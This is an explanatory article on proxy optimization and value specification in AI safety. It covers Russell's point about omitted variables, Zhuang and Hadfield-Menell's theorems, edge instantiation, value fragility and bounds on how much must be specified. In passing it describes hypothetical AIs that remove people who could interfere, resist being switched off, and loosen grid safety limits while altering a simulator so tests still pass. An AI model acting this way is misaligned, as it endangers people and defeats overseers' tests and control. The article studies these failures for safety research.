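*Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, a forum post from December 2024, draws an analogy with thermodynamics. It defines cognitive work as directed changes in the world's information content that are unlikely to happen by chance, and compares a data center running AI models to a power plant. Nuclear fission is useful only under extreme conditions that would kill a person, so it needs equally extreme safety measures. Similarly, people evolved to cope with surroundings of limited speed and complexity, and large numbers of thinking machines might exceed those limits. The post also compares a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to a boulder perched on a hillside, because the danger in both comes from an improbable arrangement of ordinary parts.

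The post suggests that many AI systems, each making sensible decisions, could together sustain patterns that leave people with less control, even if none of them has a bad goal. Water molecules form a whirlpool in a similar way.

A commenter called the analogy between cognitive work and thermodynamic work superficial. Thermodynamics has laws that let it make useful statements about work, and the commenter doubted that anyone could track cognitive work in a similar way, since algorithms can be copied, passwords can unlock optimization, and it is unclear where the cognitive work that evolution put into us came from. Energy is conserved, so a boulder can do only as much damage as its height allows, and somebody has to push it back up before it can do more. But a password works just as well after a thousand uses, and copying it doesn't weaken it.

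Another commenter correctly held that cognitive work is literally physical work, because training lowers the entropy of the weights and so requires a minimum amount of energy. But even if training fixed every bit of a trillion 16-bit weights, the minimum set by Landauer's bound would be only about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules, twice the figure for the drive.

The first commenter also asked about a model trained on labels from a cryptographic random number generator. Such a model has undergone as much optimization as a useful one, but the result is useless. Someone replied that information theory provides the missing laws, and compared the useless model to a power plant made of dark matter, which may hold plenty of energy but lacks a chain of couplings to anything we want to move. When a model trained on chemistry narrows a question from four equally likely answers to two, it removes one bit of uncertainty,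 but only because the wording of the question connects those answers to something the model has learned. This is a reasonable account of why one model is useful and the other isn't. It also means that stored optimization isn't dangerous in itself, since its effects depend on what it is coupled to.

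## Why do variables left out of the target get pushed to extremes?

A shared budget is one way a target can be linked to things outside it. Suppose a school pays for exam coaching and music lessons from the same budget. A head teacher judged only on exam results has a reason to cut the music lessons, even if she likes music.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

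Variables left out of the target are often pushed to extremes, but not always. A chemical plant whose objective mentions only yield may get its highest yield at a moderate temperature. An optimizer has a reason to push an omitted variable to an extreme when each further push frees up something it can use toward the objective.

### Why the best point lies at an edge

Suppose three quantities, *a*, *b* and *c*, share a total of 30, and an optimizer's objective always rises with *a* and *b* but does not depend on *c*. If *c* is above its lowest possible value, moving some of its share to *a* would raise the objective. So the objective can only be highest when *c* is at its minimum.

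At a maximum inside the region of possible states, a smooth objective has zero slope in every direction. An objective that always rises with *a* has no maximum inside the region, so if it has one at all, it lies on the boundary. An objective with a peak can have its maximum inside the region. For example, a thermostat set to 20°C does best at a temperature well inside the range that the heating can reach.

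Yudkowsky calls the resulting problem edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes it as the hypothesis that, for most utility functions we might try to write down or teach, the maximum will lie at an edge of the solution space that looks like a weird extreme to us. Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, and Yudkowsky replied that this would lead an AI to fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. A given amount of matter makes the most faces when each is as small as possible, so maximizing their number also minimizes their size, even though size isn't part of the goal.

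Arbital distinguishes this problem from ambiguity. Many things count as smiling faces, and one picked at random might not be what we had in mind. But a maximizer picks the highest-scoring option, which tends to be an extreme one. Bensinger's thought experiment is a different argument, because it draws a plan at random from all those that work. A system that took a typical successful plan could succeed at a hard task without going to an extreme.

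### A model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out a mathematical model of the problem. They describe the world by *L* attributes that people care about, written *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), with higher values being better. For a video site, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The model makes the following assumptions:

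- Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ.
- A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. This represents limited resources, since having more of any attribute leaves less room for the others.
- People's true utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and also rises strictly with every attribute.
- The optimizer has a proxy, an objective that stands in for true utility. It is continuous, rises strictly with each attribute it mentions, and ignores at least one attribute.
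- The optimizer moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, and the proxy eventually gets as close as possible to its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

The model assumes nothing else about the path. Their Theorem 1 says that if the path converges to a state *s*\*, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ that the proxy omits}$$

The proof is the exchange argument already used for *a*, *b* and *c*. As long as an omitted attribute is above its lower bound, trading some of it away still raises the proxy.

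Pushing an omitted variable to an extreme needn't be bad for people. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives a case with two attributes, *x* and *y*, that can sum to at most 5. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Moving one unit from *x* to *y* raises true utility by 1, so driving *x* to its minimum is also best for true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition to get a harmful result. For every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and true utility of at least *u* must be compact when the lower bounds are ignored. Here, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction must therefore make it infeasible or bring its true utility below *u*.

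Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy will bring true utility down to *u* or lower, for any *u*, as long as an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound (Theorem 2). By compactness, some state has the highest proxy value among those with true utility of at least *u*. Lowering the omitted attribute from there makes room to raise one that the proxy includes, which raises the proxy further. The proxy's overall maximum must therefore lie among states with true utility below *u*. Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimized along a path where true utility keeps returning to at least a fixed level.

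Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks toward zero. *U* and *C* must also be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and every attribute must keep using at least some fixed amount of the constraint per unit.

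The paper's abstract includes the phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility", but the theorem gets this result by allowing the attributes' lower bounds to be as low as necessary. If those bounds are fixed, the damage may be limited. In the paper's video example, true utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. True utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. But if no attribute can go below zero, the total can't either. Maximizing a proxy that adds up revenue and engagement would then produce about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute.

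### Three attributes and a budget of 30

We can calculate the rise and fall using the earlier example, in which *a*, *b* and *c* always sum to 30. Let true utility be ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each attribute then has diminishing returns, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. The proxy is ln *a* + ln *b*, and *c* cannot fall below 0.1. Suppose the optimizer starts at (2, 2, 26) and keeps *a* and *b* equal as it moves resources out of *c*.

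| State (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 26) | 1.39 | 4.64 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| (14.95, 14.95, 0.1) | 5.41 | 3.11 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility reaches its highest possible value at (10, 10, 10) and then falls to well below where it started. Someone who saw only the first half would have good reason to think the proxy was working.

At the midpoint, all three attributes have a sensitivity of 1/10, so the loss from a small transfer out of *c* equals the gain elsewhere. By the end, the sensitivity of *c* is 10 and that of *a* is about 0.067, so the loss from the last small transfer is about 150 times the gain.

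Most of the harm comes very late. True utility doesn't drop below its starting value until *c* is under about 0.48. After that, each tenfold cut in *c* takes off another 2.3 or so, with no limit as *c* approaches zero. (Because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, a "low enough" lower bound here means one close enough to zero.)

The shared total also makes the variables depend on each other, unlike the independent switches in the room. Suppose that, without the optimizer, every way of dividing the 30 into three nonnegative parts would be equally likely. A target of *a* + *b* ≥ 20 would take about 0.85 bits of optimization and could leave *c* with as much as 10. Raising the target to 29.9 would take about 7.2 bits and leave *c* with at most 0.1, no matter who chose the plan or how. In this world, a harder target does force down the variable it omits. But the damage to *c* comes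 from the fixed total rather than the number of bits, since filling a hard drive takes 8 trillion bits and can be harmless.

### Whether the lower bound comes to the rescue

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail. In one way it is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. In his example, two nonnegative attributes must satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, true utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x*. Optimization ends at about (4.25, 0), which is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3) but a small gain from (2, 2). Similarly, with the budget of 30, if *c* couldn't fall below 0.5, true utility would rise slightly, from 4.64 to 4.69.

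Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If utility never falls below some level, then at that level the set in the condition contains every state that satisfies *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and it extends to infinity in the direction of having less of everything. Yet a limit on how bad things can get doesn't make a proxy safe. Neth passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function that keeps true utility between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states, and optimizing the proxy still leads to the same corner.

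He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. If this condition holds and the path converges, Theorem 1 implies that people end up worse off than they started. The budget of 30 satisfies Actual Balance when the lower bound on *c* is 0.1 but not when it is 0.5.

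This condition needs only a ranking of states, so it avoids debate over how to scale utility. But it assumes much of what one would like to prove. Theorem 1 shows that the omitted attribute reaches its minimum, but one has to judge case by case whether this is worse than the present. As Neth acknowledges, the results also concern the long run and don't indicate how soon things will start to go wrong.

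He also notes that the model is limited to "subset proxies", which omit whole attributes. A proxy could instead include everything people care about but weight it wrongly, as when someone who doesn't know the right weights simply adds two attributes together. It could also track something merely correlated with what people want. Theorem 1 covers some proxies of this last kind, because its proof requires only that the proxy strictly increase with the attributes it includes. If people care only about *x* and the proxy is *y*, *x* still goes to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

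*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) responds to this limitation with a similar model in which a proxy can fail even when it mentions every attribute.

### Holding still, or stopping in time

One of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to require the optimizer to keep every omitted attribute at its current value. If the proxy equals true utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But this can also prevent improvement. At (2, 2, 26), holding *c* at 26 leaves 4 for *a* and *b*, and they already split it evenly, which is the best split, so true utility stays at 4.64. The optimizer would also have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is hard.

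Another remedy is to let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the optimizer off. In the worst case this isn't enough, because the optimizer might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in one it includes, before anyone could react. The only strategy guaranteed to prevent this is to switch the optimizer off immediately, which gains nothing.

Assuming that the optimizer is efficient gives a better result. Efficient means roughly that it changes an omitted attribute only as much as raising the proxy requires. The person should then choose a proxy that mentions the attributes with the highest sensitivities, because near the current state, any efficient improvement in this proxy also improves true utility. At (2, 2, 26), the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5 and about 0.04, so the proxy should mention *a* and *b* until the state reaches (10, 10, 10),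 where the sensitivities are equal. The person has to check often enough to stop there, and the optimizer mustn't interfere with the switch.

Combining the two remedies can lead to the best state. In each round, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer holds the rest fixed. Starting from (2, 2, 26), a round that trades *c* for *a* could end at (14, 2, 14), with a true utility of 5.97. Trading *a* for *b* could then lead to (8, 8, 14), with a true utility of 6.80, and further rounds would approach (10, 10, 10).

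Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He also considers a less demanding strategy, in which people optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better one. They would only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. Watching the proxy wouldn't reveal the decline, since it keeps rising past (10, 10, 10).

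### Variables with no reason to move

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a single constraint limits all the attributes together. Suppose we add a fourth attribute, *d*, that increases true utility and has its own limit of 5. Lowering *d* doesn't allow *a* or *b* to increase, so the exchange argument doesn't apply, and the proxy is equally high whatever the value of *d*. An optimizer might still change *d* by accident, but optimizing the proxy wouldn't systematically lower it.

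An omitted variable may even help the objective. A farmer who wants only to maximize milk production still has to feed the cows. Lowering such a variable hurts the objective, which contradicts the assumption that less of it always makes room for more of the others. But the objective protects the variable only as far as it is useful. It gives the farmer no reason to improve the cows' comfort except where that affects the milk.

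The proxy may also stop rising. If raising *a* or *b* above 12 adds nothing to the proxy, the optimizer can stop there and leave *c* at 6, with a true utility of 6.76. Taking more from *c* would neither raise nor lower the proxy, so the optimizer is indifferent between leaving *c* at 6 and cutting it to 0.1, and the outcome depends on how it breaks ties.

A modest goal might seem safe for the same reason. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests Russell's remark on an AI that makes widgets. Making as many as possible could favor taking over the world, whereas making 15 might take only a more efficient version of the usual method. But suppose that its utility is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets, and that random events affect production. Its expected utility is then

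$$-\mathrm{Var}(v) - (E[v] - 15)^2$$

where *E*[*v*] is the average number and Var(*v*) is the variance, or how widely the number scatters around that average. Ordinary good work can bring the second term to zero. The first term still rewards reducing the variance to an unusually low level, and the AI might do this by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who could interfere.

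The optimizer can gain at most the remaining variance from further control. If that variance is 0.01, even a small penalty for using resources could outweigh the gain. Without such a penalty, a strict maximizer would pursue any gain, however small.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the environment is perfectly known. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does leave out uncertainty, and a planner that might need *c* later has a reason to keep some in reserve. But it would preserve *c* only as a possible means to its goal. Uncertainty could also give the planner a reason to seize *c* as insurance, so the effect depends on whether it can deal with surprises more easily by taking more control or by leaving things as they are.

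Arbital has an example in which an AI must put at least four buckets of water in a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so extra water has no value in itself. But adding more water might raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so an expected utility maximizer would keep adding it even if that flooded the room.

One could instead tell the AI to accept any plan that is at least 99.9% likely to work. Flooding the room would still be acceptable, and an earlier stage of the search might favor it for an unrelated reason, such as the plan taking up less disk space. According to Arbital, one such optimizing stage anywhere in the AI's thinking is enough to make it prefer flooding to the tidy plan. The AI might also reach the 99.9% threshold by building a second AI that maximizes expected utility.

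## How much must be specified before a rearranged world is a good one?

Changing something that a target leaves unspecified isn't always bad. Engineers who drain a marsh to build a road may also rid the district of malaria, even though their plans don't mention the disease. Such a change does harm only if people preferred things as they were, so the argument from narrow targets needs a reason to expect that they usually would.

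In principle, the target specification could name everything that people want to keep. Whether that is practical depends on how many bits it takes to specify the target, which can differ greatly from the number of bits it takes to hit it. For example, 20 switches can form 1,048,576 patterns. Suppose 1,000 of them would start a fire, and the target is any other pattern. If all patterns are equally likely, the room is safe 99.9% of the time, so hitting the target takes only about 0.0014 bits of optimization. But if the dangerous patterns follow no rule, specifying the target means listing them, which takes about 11,500 bits. The target "all switches on" takes only three words to specify, but 20 bits of optimization to hit.

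Much of what people value in everyday life is like the room that mustn't catch fire. Tomorrow's air, for example, will almost certainly be breathable if nobody interferes with it. Countless other conditions also take hardly any optimization to preserve, but nobody could list them all.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

A robot might work out part of the list by looking around. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, note that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot could infer that she wants the vase intact, because she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it.

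Suppose a careless person has a 1 in 4 chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room, and a careful person never breaks it. After ten crossings by a careless person, the vase would be intact only 5.6% of the time. Finding it intact after Alice has crossed ten times therefore multiplies the odds that she is careful by about 18.

The method of Shah and colleagues does this in general. It describes each state by features, such as the number of broken vases, and looks for the weights *θ* on those features that make the current state *s*₀ most probable, summing over every past that could have led to it:

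$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

In the model, Alice acts almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always takes an option that is much better than the rest. The robot also has to know how the environment works, and programmers have to supply the features by hand. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

The new method was compared with two penalties, one for any change in the features and one for making states harder to reach. All three kept the robot away from the vase. In a room with a toy train on a track, the penalty for change led the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In another test, the robot had no instructions, but someone had already put two apples in a basket near some trees. Only the new method led the robot to pick more apples.

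The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival was then no evidence of what she wanted, so the robot walked straight through it. The method would also miss some of the things people need most. Nobody has had to hold back from using up the oxygen in the atmosphere, so its abundance doesn't show that anyone wants it. The world suits people partly because they shaped it and partly because evolution shaped them to fit it, and only the changes people made leave this kind of clue.

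*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. Since footprints would show, the clean carpet suggests people have been avoiding it. Other work uses records of behavior instead. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a robot uses a few demonstrations to interpret a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple".

### One missing value

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that if the robot learns most of the list but not all of it, the result might be worthless rather than nearly as good as what people wanted. His main example is boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that lacked boredom but had almost every other human value might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries without ever making any. A third might make real discoveries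 with nobody conscious to appreciate them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be so damaging, not that every omission would. The damage depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has 100 good qualities, each with a score from 0 to 1. If its worth is the sum of the scores, a quality falling to 0 lowers that worth by at most 1% of the maximum. If its worth is the product, the same loss reduces it to 0. In his examples, values seem to multiply, since a pleasure may be worth little on its millionth identical repetition.

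The omitted quality also has to disappear or nearly disappear. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it falls to its minimum because it competes with the other qualities for resources. Yudkowsky gives a different reason why boredom would disappear if it were left out. An efficient optimizer explores only as long as exploring is useful, then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. He regards the human taste for novelty for its own sake as an accident of evolution that other minds needn't share.

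A reader of the LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* objected that things can be plentiful without anyone maximizing them. The modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide, for example, although nobody is trying to. An omitted value could likewise survive as a by-product of whatever the optimizer pursues, but only by luck.

Yudkowsky mostly states his conclusion in the post, and says the full case rests on about three quarters of his earlier writing for the same blog. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility more narrowly, as the tendency of slightly different values to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. Under this definition, a weaker optimizer with slightly wrong values might do little harm.

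### The cost of describing a safe outcome

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum for how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. In their model, the agent chooses a policy, a complete rule for how to behave, and the environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy. The true reward function *r*\* scores every outcome by how much the designer wants it. The agent works from a proxy, *r̂*, which also scores only outcomes, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

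They define two reference points:

- **Contemporary value.** An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The contemporary value, *V*₀, is the best expected true reward that any such policy can achieve.
- **Primordial value.** An uninformed reward function contains no information about either one, but the agent maximizing it still knows the environment. The primordial value, *V̄*, is the best expected true reward that results from maximizing any such function.

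A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would do everything in its power to reach the states that scored highest under that goal, which might look nothing like the world we know. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect the contemporary value to be much higher than the primordial value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between the two. This threshold must be at least *V̄* + *σ̄*/2, where *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best uninformed reward function.

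The mutual information *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) is the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer describes their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least that many bits. The main theorem gives a lower bound on this number, under the following assumptions:

- Outcomes, policies and environments can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the primordial value isn't negative.
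- The agent knows the environment and always finds a policy that maximizes expected proxy reward. The proxy has a highest-ranked outcome, a second-highest and so on, and the agent breaks ties by looking only at outcomes.
- Given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. The designer has to fix it before the agent learns how the world works.
- The true reward is independent of which distributions over outcomes are achievable.
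- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another.
- Once the agent's policy has fixed the probabilities of the outcomes, chance alone decides which one occurs.

If the agent's expected true reward is at least *V*†, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\big)$$

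Here *p*_att(*o*), the attainability of outcome *o*, is the chance that an agent trying to bring about *o* would succeed, averaged over the possible environments. Bern(*p*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *p*.

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose that one outcome in 1,048,576 is safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. We can picture the outcomes in 1,000 groups, only one of which is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group.

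Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The top-ranked outcome in a group must be safe half the time, on average across the groups. Raising its chance of being safe from one in a million to one half takes 9 bits. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer must convey at least 9,000 bits in total. If only one outcome in a billion were attainable, the minimum would be 9 billion bits.

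These bits measure how much information the designer has to convey. The bound doesn't involve the probability that the outcome would have occurred without the agent, so it doesn't measure how hard the target is to hit.

### Why doing nothing is safe in the model

In the same simple case, suppose that 90% of policies are safe. An agent that picks a policy at random then gets an expected reward of 0.9, while one that maximizes a random goal gets about 0.000001. The rewards can differ this much because most policies may lead to the few outcomes that are both attainable and safe. An agent that chooses by outcome ignores how many policies lead to each one, and may seek out a rare policy that leads to a different outcome.

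Marklund and colleagues assume this gap in their model. The assumption is reasonable if people have arranged the world to stay livable when a machine does nothing or acts randomly. In their example of an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid, an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

But an agent could also learn from the gap. If most policies are safe, then the outcome when the agent does nothing is probably safe too. The theorem assumes that the proxy doesn't depend on the environment given the true reward, so it doesn't cover approaches that use this clue, such as that of Shah and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants as it acts, including from the environment itself, and leave the question of when that would avert catastrophe to future work.

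The theorem also applies only to objectives that score outcomes. "Do nothing" is a very short instruction, and in this model it would typically achieve roughly the contemporary value, but it specifies a policy rather than an outcome. Objectives that judge actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people, have the same advantage. But designers can't use them to specify a task that nobody knows how to do. With an objective that scores outcomes, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

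### How large the bound really is

The bound also assumes that arbitrary optimized worlds have almost no value, and it depends heavily on that assumption. If 40% of outcomes were safe instead of one in a million, the 9,000 bits in the example would fall to about 29.

For the grid software, Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that has to minimize outages and pass regular simulation tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid either step after discovering it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The researchers estimate that specifying a single outcome, a complete record of what the agent will observe, might take terabytes. They add that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes in case some are unattainable.

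This estimate seems too high, because the KL term in the bound depends on the share of outcomes that are safe rather than on how long each one takes to write down. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 20 bits, even if a full description of it would fill a hard drive.

Similar outcomes also tend to be similarly good, but the main theorem doesn't include this. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of cells instead of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this needn't lower the bound much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

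Sometimes they will be. But suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the 9,000 bits fall to about 14. For a broad cell, such as every future in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt, it seems likely that a capable agent could reach at least one of the outcomes.

### A little optimization can help

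Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable agent can benefit from a poor proxy. They start with the uniform distribution *P*₀ over the best uninformed policies and shift it toward policies with high expected proxy reward:

$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

Here *f̂*(*π*) is the expected proxy reward of policy *π*, and *λ* is the optimization pressure. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies have some chance of differing in true value. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy that conveys at most that many bits and a positive optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

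The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. As pressure increases from zero, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to the strength of the copy times the average variance in true value among the policies in *P*₀. Suppose that in every environment half of these policies are worth 0.8 and half are worth 1, which gives a variance of 0.01. If the copy is a tenth as strong as the true reward, the expected true reward initially rises by 0.001 per unit of pressure. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular amount of improvement, and a proxy built in some other way might not help at any pressure.

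### Two trains and one wrong number

Cross and colleagues consider a designer who can check that an agent's values are close to human values. Their optimizer is a rule that takes a value function *g*, a starting distribution *p* over states of the world and an amount of power *k*, and returns a new distribution. When *k* is zero, the rule returns *p* unchanged. As *k* increases, the expected value of *g* never falls. As *k* grows without limit, the expected value approaches *g*'s highest value, so all the probability moves to states where *g* is arbitrarily close to that value.

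One example is the Boltzmann optimizer. For a finite set of states,

$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

This has the same form as the less capable agent in Goldilocks' Law, but it reweights states of the world instead of policies.

Let *f* be the human value function. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution that gives all states some probability, the expected value of *f* falls to its lowest possible level as optimization power grows without limit. If the expected value is only guaranteed to end up at or below some level *η*, *g* is *η*-catastrophic.

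They illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each can go straight or turn. If both turn, they crash. The agent's values match human values in every state except the crash:

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

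If all four states are equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimizer with the agent's values produces the results below. The last column gives the results for an optimizer with the correct human values.

| Power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | With correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

More optimization power makes things better when the values are correct, but it makes a crash almost certain when one number is wrong. The crash is one of four equally likely states, so reaching it takes only 2 bits of optimization power, no matter how large *k* is.

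### Three tests that a bad proxy can pass

In the finite version of their model, the designer guarantees that the agent disagrees with humans about at most a fraction *β* of states. If humans don't regard any state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee whenever *β* is at least 1 divided by the number of states. As in the railway example, the proof raises the worst state's value to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. To rule out such a proxy, the designer would have to allow no errors. With 20 switches instead of two, this would mean getting all 1,048,576 settings right.

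The more perfect states there are, the more states a proxy must be wrong about to be catastrophic. If five of 100 states have the top value of 1 and humans assign at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least six states. It must undervalue all five perfect ones, since otherwise an optimizer might settle on one of them, and it must also overvalue a bad one.

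The continuous version represents the world, such as the positions of all the atoms in a box, as a point in a cube with any number of dimensions. Value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The designer samples a state from some probability density, and the test requires the agent's value for that state to be within *α* of the human value, except with a probability of less than *β*. A catastrophic proxy can pass however small *α* and *β* are. The main step in constructing one is to add a narrow spike in value at a state that humans consider the worst possible. The spike can be narrow enough that sampling almost never finds it, but a strong enough optimizer will reach that state.

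If there were a limit on how steeply values could change, the spike couldn't be arbitrarily narrow, and a thorough enough test would find it. Such a test might still be impractical, because in 20 dimensions a ball with a radius of 0.1 takes up only about 3 × 10⁻²² of the unit cube.

In the third version, the designer ensures that the agent values every attribute humans value, but the agent may trade them off differently. Cross and colleagues assume that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. Under this assumption, an *η*-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some state has a human value of *η* or less and no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction but may sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

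Suppose the earlier budget of 30 is shared among *a*, *b* and *c*, and none of them can fall below 0.1. True utility is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, with a maximum of 6.91. An agent that maximized 100*a* + *b* + *c* would choose (29.8, 0.1, 0.1), where true utility is −1.21, even lower than the 3.11 that resulted from leaving *c* out altogether. But an agent that maximized 2 ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c* would choose (15, 7.5, 7.5). Although it would give *a* twice the proper weight, true utility would be 6.74, only 0.17 below the maximum.

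Human value falls to its minimum only if the set of possible states is unusual. The set must contain a state that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other state, where a tie counts as neither better nor worse. Cross and colleagues describe such sets as "not terribly natural".

### Whether training would find the bad proxy

All of these results concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show how likely training is to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability would require a distribution over the value functions that training might produce. They consider one that favors simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the choice of programming language, a problem that also arose with Bensinger's random plans.

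Suppose a training error replaces one randomly chosen entry in the railway table with a random number between 0 and 1. The crash becomes the agent's favorite state only if its entry is the one replaced and the new value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%.

The danger grows with the number of states. Suppose that 20 switches control a larger junction, the best setting is worth 0.9, and training gets 1% of the million or so entries wrong in the same way. About 10,500 entries are random numbers, and some will almost certainly be above 0.9. A powerful optimizer would choose the setting with the highest entry, which amounts to choosing a setting at random. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on what a random setting is worth, much as the theorem of Marklund and colleagues depends on the primordial value. For arrangements of atoms, a value near zero seems plausible, since almost any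 rearrangement of a living body's atoms would kill it. But training errors needn't be scattered at random, and a trained system will often give similar values to similar states.

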